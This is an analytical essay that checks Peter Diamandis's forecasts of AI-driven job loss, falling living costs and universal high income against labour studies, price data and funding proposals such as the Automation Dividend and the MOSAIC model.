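# Peter Diamandis on AI, jobs, universal basic income and falling living costs

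## Diamandis's argument and his forecast of job loss

Peter Diamandis is an American entrepreneur and writer who studied at Harvard Medical School and then founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for technical feats. Its $10 million prize for private spaceflight went to the builders of SpaceShipOne in 2004. His 2012 book *Abundance* argued that accelerating technology would solve the world's most pressing problems. He has built a business on the same theme, a membership programme for founders and investors called Abundance360, which lists him as co-founder of two venture funds, Link-XVP and BOLD Capital. Membership costs between $12,500 and $55,000 a year, according to the programme's *Abundance Application* page. He therefore has a financial interest in the technologies whose effects he forecasts, and some of the people he advises are his customers.

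Diamandis argues that AI systems and robots will replace human labour. In his view, labour, including expert labour, is the main cost of most things, so the prices of housing, food, transport and health care would collapse once machines supply it. He uses the term demonetization for this process, in which technology makes a once expensive product or service very cheap or free. While prices are still falling, people who have lost their wages would live on regular payments. The same payment would buy more each year, until it covered a comfortable life and people could work for purpose rather than survival. *Diamandis offers his view of the future in Distinguished Speakers Series talk* (Johnson, 2018) reports that he had by 2018 told an audience in Buffalo that he wanted to separate working for purpose from working for survival, and that he expected a universal basic income.

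A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Universal basic services (UBS) are necessities such as housing, food, power and transport that everyone receives free or at low cost, instead of cash or in addition to it. Universal high income (UHI) is Elon Musk's term for a guaranteed high standard of living for all. Diamandis uses the term more narrowly in his fullest statement, the spring 2026 essay *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)*, which he presents as a thought experiment. In the essay, a basic income becomes UHI after prices collapse: "The check doesn't get bigger. The world gets cheaper."

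The rest of Diamandis's argument depends on its first step, the loss of jobs, in two ways. If machines displace few workers, few people need the payment. Prices also fall less, because on his account things get cheap when labour is no longer part of their cost. He calls this a paradox, because slowing the robots to protect jobs would also slow the fall in prices. His case therefore depends more on how much work machines will take, and how soon, than on the size of any payment.

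### The figures and where they come from

In December 2016 Diamandis wrote that robots and AI would probably take at least half of all jobs in the near term. In 2017 he cited the consulting firm McKinsey for a figure of 45 percent within 20 years. In 2026 he cited the bank Goldman Sachs for the claim that about 40 percent of US jobs are at high risk within ten years. The research behind these figures measures several different things, and the large numbers in it are not forecasts of jobs lost.

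A figure close to one half was already widely cited by 2016. It came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could perform all of an occupation's tasks. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and nine job traits, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. The 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

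The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring about 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score measures whether the experts' judgements were consistent, not whether the jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne called the occupations potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to forecast how the mix of occupations would change, and they considered only jobs that existed in 2010, which excluded any new kind of work.

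The 45 percent figure comes from a 2015 McKinsey Quarterly article, *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, and is a share of work activities. McKinsey's researchers broke US jobs down into roughly 2,000 activities, checked each against 18 capabilities that machines might have, and concluded that existing technology could automate 45 percent of paid activities but fewer than 5 percent of entire occupations. About 60 percent of occupations could have 30 percent or more of their activities automated, which would change a job without necessarily ending it. The researchers said they had no definitive view of the pace of automation, and the 20-year date is not theirs.

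The 40 percent is harder to trace, because Goldman's published figures are different. California Insider quotes the bank's 2023 report, which estimated that about two-thirds of jobs had some exposure to automation and that generative AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work. Fortune (2026) reported that two Goldman analysts, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, estimated in January 2026 that AI could automate 25 percent of US work hours. The bank's estimates of how many people will lose their jobs are lower. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), published in March, Briggs expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers over about ten years and to add 0.6 percentage points to unemployment if the change is gradual. By July he had raised the share to 9 percent, or 15 million workers, according to GPA's *Goldman Sachs forecasts AI could displace 15 million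 workers* (2026). That is still less than a quarter of the share Diamandis attributes to the bank.

The nearest match to his figure is another McKinsey number. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in November that the firm's research institute had placed around 40 percent of US jobs in highly automatable categories. Diamandis may have confused the two firms, though that is only a guess. The McKinsey report, *Agents, robots, and us*, says its estimates of automation potential are "not a forecast of job losses".

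### Why he thinks there is nowhere to retrain

The percentages in Diamandis's forecasts have fallen slightly over ten years, while his reasoning has become much more pessimistic. In his earlier posts he worried about the speed of change but expected society to adapt, and he still held something like this view in the autumn of 2025. In *Why AI Job Loss Is Actually Job Liberation*, a newsletter that ended with an invitation to enrol in Abundance360, Diamandis (2025) endorsed LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's view that technological revolutions create more jobs than they destroy in the long run. He added that entrepreneurs were building the businesses that would employ millions in roles that did not yet exist.

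About six months later he had given up that reassurance. He now argues that earlier machines disrupted one sector at a time, and workers moved to a neighbouring one, from the farm to the factory and later to the office. Language models and humanoid robots, he says, affect every sector at once, so there is no neighbouring kind of work to retrain for. He adds that retraining takes years, and by then AI will have learned to do the new job too.

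He contrasts job loss from AI with the return of American soldiers to civilian life under the GI Bill of 1944. By his figures, the law reintegrated 16 million people with education subsidies, cheap home loans and income support, and unemployment among veterans peaked at only 3 percent. He credits the result to a postwar manufacturing boom that had jobs ready for them. The GI Bill supported veterans while they moved into those jobs, but workers displaced by AI have no comparable jobs to move into, so their income support would have to be permanent.

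In 1944, before the boom, many economists expected the end of war orders to bring back the mass unemployment of the 1930s. People at the time could not say with much confidence which sector would absorb the workers, so our inability to name one today is weaker evidence that none exists than Diamandis takes it to be.

Diamandis has since written about the disruption much more calmly. In *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, a post of 9 November, Diamandis (2026) ranked American technological upheavals on his own scoring system. He put AI and robotics seventh, behind railways, textile mills and farm machinery among others, and gave them 4 out of 10 for job disruption. The score covers 2025 and 2026, while the earlier essay looks a decade ahead, so the two views are compatible. But the essay also dates the start of mass displacement to 2025–2028, so the score will have to rise soon if he is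 right.

### What has happened to employment so far

Diamandis's strongest argument for his forecast concerns young people. In *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People*, an essay of 31 October, Diamandis (2026) compares two of them. A 22-year-old biology graduate has applied for 511 jobs, and the grocery chain Whole Foods rejected her after a chatbot interview. A 27-year-old engineer at Cisco has unlimited use of AI and two years to rewrite 98 percent of the company's old code with a team of two. Diamandis concludes that companies are automating entry-level work before anyone knows how newcomers will advance in their careers. He concedes that economic cycles, companies' hiring decisions and long-standing faults in recruiting also weaken the job market.

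The first story is weaker evidence of machines replacing workers than it seems, because the AI the graduate met was a chatbot screening applicants for a shop that was still hiring people. The engineer had already co-founded a start-up that Cisco bought, so he is an unusual example of a young person finding a way into the job market.

Payroll data give the worry firmer support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, to track employment by age and occupation from before the spread of generative AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, they found that employment fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work, after accounting for shocks that affected whole firms. Employment among older workers in the same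 occupations held steady or grew. Diamandis soon cited the result in his newsletter *End of Jobs, Rise of Entrepreneurship* (2025), but he wrote that employment had fallen 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, without mentioning that the finding concerned the youngest workers or that the fall was relative to less exposed work.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no wider effect in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots fared no differently from those that had not, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since, so the result is better evidence about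 the first chatbots than about current ones. It is also compatible with the Stanford finding, since a sharp loss among a small group of beginners may barely change the average for all workers.

More recent American estimates are small but no longer zero. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (April 2026) estimates that AI cut monthly job growth by roughly 16,000 over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage point, after counting the jobs AI helped to create. If 15 million workers are 9 percent of the workforce, Diamandis's 40 percent is about 67 million. Losing that many jobs in ten years would mean an average of about 550,000 a month, roughly thirty times the Goldman Sachs estimate. Not every job "at high risk" will necessarily disappear, though losses could also accelerate.

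The unemployment rate, which Diamandis gives as 4.1 percent for October 2026, may also be a poor measure of this kind of damage. The Miami Herald reported in the summer of 2026 that employers have often stopped refilling junior posts without laying anyone off, and cited a survey in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI. The rate fell in June mainly because 507,000 people stopped looking for work. The damage does show in the unemployment rate for technology workers aged 20 to 30, however, which Outsource Accelerator reports has risen by nearly three percentage points since early 2025.

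It is less clear that young workers will suffer longest. Lichtenberg (2026) describes research by two other Goldman economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, who used four decades of data on individual Americans to study what happens to people after technology eliminates their jobs. The harm can last for years, but recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover. This offers some reassurance to young workers who lose a job, but perhaps less to those who can't find a first one.

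### New work, and whether machines will do that too

Economists usually reply to forecasts like Diamandis's that new tasks create new work. Machines take over some tasks, costs fall and incomes rise, and people spend the difference on work that nobody did for a living before. AllMind's *Humans could go the way of horses*, a summary of the Briggs and Dong paper, reports that only 40 percent of today's workers are in jobs that existed 85 years ago. Goldman Sachs expects AI to bring jobs that need AI skills, new specialisms in fields such as health care, and more of the services that people buy as they get richer. About a million Americans already work in occupations that emerged in the last 30 years in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching. The bank estimates that job creation would need to run only about 5 percent faster to reabsorb the 15 million.

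Diamandis answers that the historical pattern held because each machine could do only a limited range of things, which left people free to move to other work. A system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would break the pattern, and data from the age of steam or the typewriter cannot rule this out. This is a serious point, but his conclusion follows only if machines are both capable of the new work and cheaper than people at it, in nail salons and on building sites as well as in offices. The evidence for this part of the claim is slight. Among the signs of historic adoption in his November post, Diamandis lists more than 1,250 operating hours by Figure's humanoid robots at a BMW plant, which is about seven months of one full-time job.

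Over the next few years, the more likely problem is that people looking for work won't suit the jobs available. Growth in data centres and power supply is creating demand for electricians, lineworkers and construction crews, while home care and cleaning also need staff. Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, warns that workers leaving the knowledge industries may not suit such jobs. The 45-year-old logistics manager in Diamandis's essay could be out of work for years in a town that is short of electricians. In that case, there would still be jobs that retraining and income support could help people move into, as there were in 1944.

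## How cheaper production is supposed to lower the cost of living

Diamandis expects the things people buy to become far cheaper if machines take over most paid work. He bases this on what happened to photography. People had to pay for film and prints, while taking another picture on a phone costs practically nothing. Similarly, search engines have replaced much of the paid reference library, and internet calling has replaced expensive long-distance calls.

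These cases depend on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Writing a navigation app may cost millions of dollars, but sending a copy to one more user costs almost nothing, so companies can give the app away and earn money from advertising. This is what Diamandis means by demonetization, and in *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)* he counts music, navigation and telephone calls among the products already demonetized.

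Diamandis's best-known example is that a smartphone replaces about $900,000 worth of older products. The figure comes from *Abundance*, where he and his co-author Steven Kotler added up the inflation-adjusted launch prices of devices such as video cameras, music players and game consoles. A videoconferencing system and a satellite navigation receiver, both from the early 1980s, make up more than nine-tenths of the total. Hardly any households bought either one, so hardly any saved that money when phones took over their functions.

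Readers commenting on a 2012 Econlib blog post, *From Diamandis and Kotler's Abundance*, raised similar doubts about who had owned the older devices and what they had cost. One had bought an alarm clock for about $15 and used it for 15 years. Another worked out that only about 4 percent of Americans had a mobile phone in 1992. The $900,000 figure shows how far the price of certain capabilities has fallen, and people who could never have afforded them are better off for having them. But a family saved only what it used to spend on film, maps, records and calls, which was a small part of its budget.

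### From digital copies to physical goods

Diamandis expects the prices of transport, housing, health care, food, education and energy to collapse as those of digital products did, because machines can reproduce human labour and expertise at a marginal cost close to zero. This is plausible for the skill itself, since once one robot can lay bricks, copying its software to another costs almost nothing. But the builder still has to pay for the robot, the bricks, the power and the land, so how far the price can fall depends on how much of it was labour.

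For transport, he puts the marginal cost of a mile in a driverless taxi at $0.20 to $0.40, counting electricity, maintenance and software. He says the average American household drives 13,500 miles a year and spends $12,000 on transport. He calculates the saving only at $0.20 a mile, which cuts the bill to $2,700 and saves $9,300. At $0.40, the bill would be $5,400 and the saving $6,600.

Both figures cover only an operator's running costs. A fare must also pay for the car, insurance, cleaning and the miles the car drives empty between passengers. If a third of its miles are empty, a running cost of $0.20 a mile becomes $0.30 per paid mile. The mileage also looks too low. The Federal Highway Administration's long-standing average is about 13,500 miles a year per driver, while $12,000 is roughly what a whole household spends. A household with two average drivers would pay $5,400 a year at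 his lower figure. At his upper figure it would pay $10,800, which is not much less than it pays now.

The gap between Diamandis's estimate and what his own figures imply is larger for housing. He says that labour is 40 to 50 percent of the cost of building a house and that robots will cut labour costs by 50 to 70 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a total saving of 20 to 35 percent, so a $350,000 home would cost between $227,500 and $280,000. He says it would cost $110,000. Even if labour were half the cost and robots reduced it to zero, the home would cost $175,000.

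His percentages also apply to the cost of construction, whereas the price of a home includes the land. If the land under the $350,000 home is worth $70,000, the most favourable of his figures lowers the price only to $252,000. Robots could also reduce the cost of timber, cement and windows, which take labour to produce, but most of the remaining fall would probably have to come from land.

Diamandis argues that technology could make the country's large supply of cheap land usable. People pay a premium to live near jobs, hospitals, schools and shops. They would no longer need to live so close if AI provided medical advice, teaching moved online, satellite internet made remote work possible anywhere and self-driving cars made long trips less of a burden. His forecast of job loss strengthens this argument, since people living on a guaranteed income would have no workplace to live near.

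Many people would still want to live near family and friends, and someone with a broken hip needs a hospital nearby. Building on cheap land also requires roads, water and permits, and Diamandis calls zoning reform a national priority. Even with all of that in place, cheap new houses would lower the price of existing ones only after builders had put up a great many, and new homes add only about 1 percent a year to the American housing stock. Building enough would be difficult by the early 2030s, when he expects the main fall in prices.

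Diamandis expects robotic agriculture to cut food costs by 30 to 40 percent. According to the Department of Agriculture, farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food, and the rest goes mostly to processing, transport, shops and restaurants. Even if farm produce were free, the average food bill would fall by only about 16 percent. A larger fall would also require robots in warehouses and kitchens.

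### The sum behind universal high income

In Diamandis's scenario for 2032, a household receives $36,000 a year, his estimate of what a plain but stable life costs today. Its basic costs have fallen by $21,500. He adds this saving to its income to get an effective purchasing power of $57,500 in 2024 dollars, which he calls solidly middle class.

Adding the two numbers makes sense if the household would otherwise have spent the $21,500, but it might not have. In 2016 Diamandis cited a figure of 16 percent for transport's share of household spending, or $5,760 on a budget of $36,000. A household that spends $5,760 on transport can't save $9,300 on it, so he is counting money the household never had, as with the $900,000 phone. If its transport costs fell in the same proportion as in his cheaper case, it would save about $4,460.

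Based on the spending weights in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), a household that divides its money as the average urban consumer does would spend about $12,700 of the $36,000 on shelter and $4,800 on food. If shelter became 35 percent cheaper and food 40 percent cheaper, the largest reductions in Diamandis's ranges, the household would save about $10,800, including the transport saving. If health care, education and household energy also became free, it would save another $5,100, bringing its purchasing power to about $52,000.

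The total gets close to $57,500 only if shelter costs fall by 69 percent, as they would if a $350,000 home came to cost $110,000. Even then it reaches only about $56,200, and that still assumes free health care, education and household energy. His housing calculation is therefore the one that matters most, and it is also the least secure. A household that saved $10,800 would still be much better off, and a payment that bought nearly a third more than before would be a substantial achievement.

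### The 2016 forecasts ten years on

Diamandis has made forecasts like this for long enough that they can be checked. In July 2016 he predicted that technology would sharply reduce the cost of seven categories of spending within "a decade or two": transport, food, health care, housing, energy, education and entertainment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2016) gives price levels for June of that year, the month before his prediction. The table compares them with levels in October 2026, and its last column shows whether each category became more expensive or cheaper relative to overall prices.

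| Category | Change in price, June 2016 to October 2026 | Change relative to all prices |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | +70% | +21% |
| Housing | +48% | +6% |
| Transport | +48% | +6% |
| Food | +42% | +2% |
| Education | +33% | −5% |
| Health care | +29% | −8% |
| Entertainment | +25% | −11% |
| All items | +40% | |

All seven categories cost more than they did in 2016. Education, health care and entertainment have become 5 to 11 percent cheaper relative to everything else in ten years, which is the direction he predicted but far from a collapse. The energy and transport figures look worse than they would have a year earlier because petrol prices rose 37 percent in the 12 months to October 2026, but petrol had already risen by about a third between June 2016 and October 2025.

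Prices could still fall suddenly, since the second decade of his forecast has only just begun and humanoid robots and capable AI arrived late in the first. But for housing to reach half its 2016 price by 2036, relative to prices in general, it would have to get about 7 percent cheaper every year from now on, after ten years in which its relative price rose. It is also risky to rely on falling prices to make a fixed payment grow in value. A payment of $3,000 a month that began in June 2016 and never increased would now buy what about $2,140 bought then.

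Electricity is a useful test because solar power is one of Diamandis's favourite examples and its production costs have fallen a long way. In a 2020 interview with Marketplace, a public radio programme, he put solar below two cents per kilowatt hour and was certain that it could fall below one cent within the decade. In his 2026 essay, he gives a figure of two to three cents. Household electricity prices have risen 44 percent since June 2016, slightly more than prices in general, and this slightly understates the rise because electricity prices are usually high in June. Households also pay for power lines, repairs and supply after dark, so cheaper solar generation can lower only part of their bills. Diamandis accepts that lower production costs don't guarantee lower prices, even where the savings are large enough to matter.

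### Cost disease, and whether AI can cure it

However well the technology works, a household's total costs can also stay high if some of what it buys doesn't get cheaper. Suppose a family buys two things, each costing $50, and one becomes 90 percent cheaper. The family now spends $55 instead of $100, and the cheaper item is only 9 percent of that. If its price falls by another 90 percent, the family saves just $4.50 more. Even if it becomes free, the family still spends $50 on the other item.

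Economists call this tendency cost disease, a term that usually also covers an effect on wages. The economist William Baumol's classic example was a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Factories have since become far more productive and pay their workers more, so musicians' pay has to rise too, or they will take other work. A concert therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though musicians play no less efficiently than before.

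American prices since 2016 fit the pattern fairly well. Prices rose by 15 percent for durable goods and 45 percent for services, but fell by 7 percent for communication, the most digital category. In the official weights, communication fell from 3.9 to 3.2 percent of household spending, while shelter rose from 33 to 35 percent. The shares for education and health care also fell slightly, which doesn't fit the pattern.

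Diamandis would probably reply that cost disease affects only work that machines can't do, and that AI can now do the work of teachers and doctors. In his essay, he expects AI tutors to outperform ordinary classrooms at almost no marginal cost, and AI diagnosis to cost a fraction of a specialist's fee. The investor Vinod Khosla made a similar argument in an interview with him transcribed by The Singju Post, predicting that doctors would keep only a minor role, partly for human connection. In *The Missing Tech Case for How We Create an Era of Abundance*, Leyden also expects AI to reverse 25 years of rising costs in services such as higher education.

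This reply is persuasive, and his forecast of job loss strengthens it. Cost disease raises the price of a concert because musicians could earn more elsewhere. If machines took most other jobs, musicians, nurses and carers would have fewer alternatives, and their services might get cheaper even where no machine could replace them, which would leave these workers poorer.

But expertise is only part of what people pay for. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights, physicians' services make up about a fifth of household medical spending, and hospitals, dentists, drugs and insurance make up most of the rest. A free AI doctor would therefore save the average household at most about a fifth of its medical spending, unless better diagnosis also kept people out of hospital. Making health care ten times cheaper would require machines that can nurse patients and operate on them.

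Diamandis now sets a tenfold fall in prices as the goal. In August 2026 he asked his followers on X how technology companies could regain the public's trust, and he took up one reply, which was to demonstrate abundance in health, housing, education and the cost of living. *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (Diamandis, 2026) argues that Americans oppose data centres mainly because they worry about wages and affordability, and that safety pledges won't win them over. Diamandis wants results that people can feel, such as a $400,000 house printed for $80,000, a free tutor for every child and an electricity bill cut in half.

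This is a more demanding standard than a forecast, and a better one, because anyone can check a bill. Diamandis's evidence doesn't yet meet it. For health care, he cites AI-designed proteins that work more often than human-designed ones, an AI system that analysed laboratory data in 25 minutes instead of days, and successful trials of cancer vaccines. These research advances may save lives, but none is evidence that patients pay less.

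The printed house is supposed to be 80 percent cheaper. ICON, a Texas company that builds 3D-printed homes, put its savings at up to 20 to 30 percent compared with a typical new home, according to Fortune (2022). That would bring a $400,000 house down to $280,000 at best. ICON's range is close to the 20 to 35 percent that Diamandis's figures for robotic construction imply. Halving the electricity bill is more believable, but electricity is only 2.5 percent of average household spending, so a household on $36,000 would save about $450 a year. Shelter takes up 14 times as much of the budget, and part of its cost is land in places where people want to live, which robots can't make more of.

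## Paying people through the transition

Diamandis expects jobs to disappear before prices collapse. In *From UBI to UHI (In 3 Steps)* he divides the change into three phases. Between 2025 and 2028, AI displaces workers faster than existing support can help them, and the government starts paying a basic income. Between 2028 and 2031, a charge on companies that use AI and robots, which he calls the Automation Dividend, begins to take over the cost. The main fall in prices comes between 2031 and 2035, when the payment becomes enough for a comfortable life.

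He calls the years from about 2026 to 2031 the valley. In his forecast, households without wages live on $3,000 a month while living costs are still high, and he concedes that some won't manage. He expects political anger to peak then. In 2016 he was much more confident that living costs would fall as machines took jobs, so that people's buying power would hold up. He now accepts that job losses could come years before costs fall.

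Slowing automation would leave fewer people without wages at the same time. Diamandis rejects this because it would also delay cheap goods and so lengthen the transition. But a longer wait for cheap housing matters less to people who still have a wage to pay for housing at today's prices.

Diamandis supports a 32-hour week at full pay, which would spread the remaining work across more people. He cites experiments in Iceland, in Britain and at Microsoft's Japanese division, and says that productivity held steady or improved in most cases. But these results may mean the policy would not spread work, because employers whose staff produce as much in 32 hours as they did in 40 have no reason to hire more people.

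### What $3,000 a month would cost

Diamandis bases the $3,000 on MIT's Living Wage Calculator and official data on household spending. He estimates that a plain but stable life costs about $2,200 a month in cheap rural areas and more than $4,000 in San Francisco or New York. He acknowledges that the payment may have to vary by region.

Paying 250 million adults $36,000 a year would cost $9 trillion, more than the federal budget of about $7 trillion. Diamandis calls this the wrong number. He would pay only the 50 to 80 million people who could not get through the transition without help, at a cost of $1.8 to $2.9 trillion.

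The payment would then no longer be universal. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, although he recommends cash partly because it needs no new bureaucracy. If recipients lost the whole payment when they found work, a job at $30,000 a year would leave them $6,000 worse off. He also budgets for far fewer people than he describes as in need. That group includes the 57 percent of Americans who live from one pay cheque to the next, which would be more than 140 million adults.

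It is also unclear whether the payment is per adult or per household. His cost estimate counts adults, so a couple would receive $72,000, but the household in his 2032 scenario receives $36,000. One payment to each of roughly 130 million American households would cost about $4.7 trillion.

Diamandis lowers his cost estimate by merging existing programmes into the new payment, which he says would save $400 to $600 billion in administration. Subtracting this from his costs leaves $1.2 to $2.5 trillion, not the $1 to $1.5 trillion he gives. The saving is also hard to believe, because the programmes he lists cost perhaps $3 trillion in total by his figures, and at least 13 percent of that would have to be spent on administration. Social Security, the largest, spends about half a percent of its budget on administration. Allowing 5 percent for the health programmes and 10 percent for everything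 else brings the total to only about $110 billion. Any larger saving would have to come out of benefits, and a retiree who gave up Medicare for cash would need to buy health insurance with it.

A better answer to the $9 trillion figure is that well-off people would pay much of the money back in tax. The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist has long argued for counting only the net cost. His *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* puts the cost of a payment just large enough to end official poverty at 2.67 percent of GDP. Diamandis's payment is more than twice the poverty line for a single person, so it would cost much more.

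In *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy*, Awal and Hashmi (2025) modelled a payment of $10,000 a year in the United States. Funding it required raising income taxes 43 percent above their current level. In their model, inequality fell substantially, but average welfare also fell, by as much as if people had lost 6.2 percent of their consumption. The losses might be smaller in an economy that depended less on human work, but Diamandis's payment is 3.6 times as large as the one they modelled.

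Job losses would also reduce the revenue available for these payments. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the RAND think tank, Wenger (2026) points out that taxes on labour supply two-thirds of federal revenue. If total wages and those taxes both fell by a fifth, the government would lose about $700 billion a year just as the payments began. Borrowing could cover the gap for a while. But in the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a state that promises a universal income on too small a tax base ends up with explosive debt, because interest accumulates faster than the economy grows. The simulated state stays solvent if its taxes are adequate, regardless of who owns the machines.

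### The Automation Dividend

Diamandis wants the Automation Dividend to replace ordinary government funding over time. Companies above a certain size would report how much work their AI systems and robots do, measured in full-time workers. For each worker displaced, the company would pay into a National Productivity Fund, which would then pay an equal dividend to every American adult. Governments would also demand a dividend from companies in return for scarce public resources such as land, radio spectrum and access to energy. He calls this profit-sharing, because the companies benefit from publicly funded research and an educated workforce.

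He gives no rate, but his other figures imply one. If companies displace 50 million workers and the fund pays 50 million people $36,000 a year, it has to collect $36,000 a year per displaced worker. But the fund is supposed to pay all 250 million adults, and the same money would give each of them only $600 a month. Paying each adult $3,000 a month would take $180,000 a year per displaced worker, far more than most of those workers earned.

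Even a charge of $36,000 would slow automation. A company that replaced a clerk who cost it $60,000 would save only $24,000, before paying for the AI. Diamandis says the charge must be high enough to fund the transition without delaying the spread of robots, but there may be no rate that does both. It would also be hard to count the displaced workers. A company that replaces 100 clerks can report that number, but a start-up that never employed any has displaced nobody, so it might pay nothing and undercut the older firm.

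Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, wants to tax automation partly to slow it down. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026), he argues that competition drives companies to automate even when they know the job losses will hurt them. The tax would cover the damage, but companies could avoid it by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. This would give them a reason to pass their savings on to customers, which Diamandis's charge would not.

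Diamandis's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid the state's residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund shows that a payment to rich and poor alike can stay popular for decades, but it is less useful as a guide to raising the money. Alaska owned its oil, as Diamandis acknowledges, and invested part of the royalties for several years before paying anyone. Unlike an AI company, the oil couldn't move to another country. Diamandis's basic income would also be at least 18 times as large as the dividend, which he puts at $1,300 to $2,000 a year, though the 2025 payment was $1,000.

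Alex Bores, a New York politician running for Congress, proposed a more cautious dividend in April 2026. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), the money would come from a modest tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code. Payments would start only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale. Semafor reported that Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute considered such federal payments premature and too costly. Waiting for displacement answers the objection that payments are premature, and it suits the small job losses seen so far better than starting on a fixed date.

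### The MOSAIC Model

A few months before the spring essay, Diamandis endorsed another way to raise the money. He wrote *A Plan for UHI (Universal High Income)* in January 2026 with Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade and chairs the MOSAIC AI Policy Institute. The institute built its MOSAIC Model around Israel.

The model pays people through a negative income tax. Someone with no earnings receives a full top-up, which shrinks gradually as earnings rise, so taking a job always leaves them better off. This avoids the sudden loss that Diamandis's targeted payment could cause. The Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* also favours a negative income tax over the other policies among the 24 it considers, though it relies on an automated system to compare them.

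Some of the money would come from taxes on profits and capital gains. Tax rates would stay the same, but if AI made profits soar, tax revenue would rise above its earlier trend, and the government would reserve most of the excess for the payments. Diamandis puts the reserved share at 85 percent, while Schreiber's own summary in The Jerusalem Post gives 75 percent. The government would also contribute what it saved by automating its offices and merging existing benefits.

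The largest source is the dynamic VAT, a sales tax that rises as production costs fall. If a product that used to cost $100 now costs $70 to supply, the tax takes the $30 difference and the buyer still pays $100. Diamandis says no one would feel the tax.

BIEN, an international basic-income network, quotes the MOSAIC paper's estimate that the two core mechanisms would capture about a quarter of the gains from AI. According to the paper, this would be enough for a lower-middle-class income floor even at very high unemployment. Diamandis says a couple with two children and no work would receive about as much as a household at the 30th to 40th percentile of today's incomes. He says further taxes on windfall profits, land or AI services could raise the floor to about 120 percent of the median wage.

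The online simulator behind the MOSAIC AI Policy Institute's *Design Parameters* uses Israeli data and assumes that prices fall by 5 to 13 percent, depending on how capable AI becomes. This is a much smaller fall than Diamandis forecasts, and it limits how much the tax can raise. At 2024 levels of spending, a 12 percent saving on everything Israelis buy would be worth about 110 billion shekels a year, or roughly 3,000 shekels a month per household if shared equally. The simulator's target for a universal high income is 15,000 shekels a month. Israel could adjust its existing 18 percent VAT, but the United States would have to introduce a national VAT first.

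A single VAT rate would hurt some buyers. Suppose one of two $50 purchases falls to $20 and the other stays at $50. A tax of about 43 percent brings the total back to $100, but the purchase that didn't get cheaper now costs $71. If that purchase is home care, an elderly person who buys little else is worse off. A separate rate for each product would avoid this, but tax officials would have to work out how much AI had lowered the cost of each one.

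MOSAIC also conflicts with the spring essay, in which the payment stays the same and gains value because prices fall. Under a dynamic VAT, prices don't fall, so the payment has to grow. The $30 can go to the shopper as a lower price or to the government as tax, but not both. A reader commenting on the January post objected that the state would keep the cost of survival high and hand the difference back as an allowance.

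In an earlier version of the model, prices did fall. In *When Machines Replace Us*, Schreiber calculated that they would be 24 percent lower once unemployment reached 30 percent. Even then, he hoped the Bank of Israel would keep prices stable so that people would have more money instead.

A good argument for taking the $30 as tax is that lower prices save the most money for people who spend the most and do little for someone with no income. A tax lets the government direct the saving to people who have lost their wages, although they then depend on the government to keep paying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests another way to share the gains, which is to link the payment to national output or disposable income. Such a payment would grow with the economy even if prices never fell.

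The choice of tax also matters, because owners of capital could move it abroad to avoid paying. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a basic income funded by these owners would probably need international coordination for this reason. This favours MOSAIC's VAT over a heavy charge on companies. Diamandis's charge may partly avoid the problem, because it would apply to large companies that sell across the country, which could include foreign ones. Any tax may still do harm in the long run. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Ye, 2024), a Stanford simulation, tested a related policy, a programme to boost working-class savings. The programme made low-skilled millennials and members of Generation X better off, but it reduced long-run welfare and growth because of the losses that the taxes and transfers caused.

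### Whether the payments would cause inflation

Musk is less concerned about where the money comes from. In April 2026 he wrote that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that they would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services by far more than the money supply grew. That reasoning is sound if robots do produce enough, since prices rise when spending grows faster than the supply of things to buy.

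Widerquist replies that this is possible but that no government could rely on it year after year. As recipients spent more, the government would probably have to tax wealthier people to reduce their spending.

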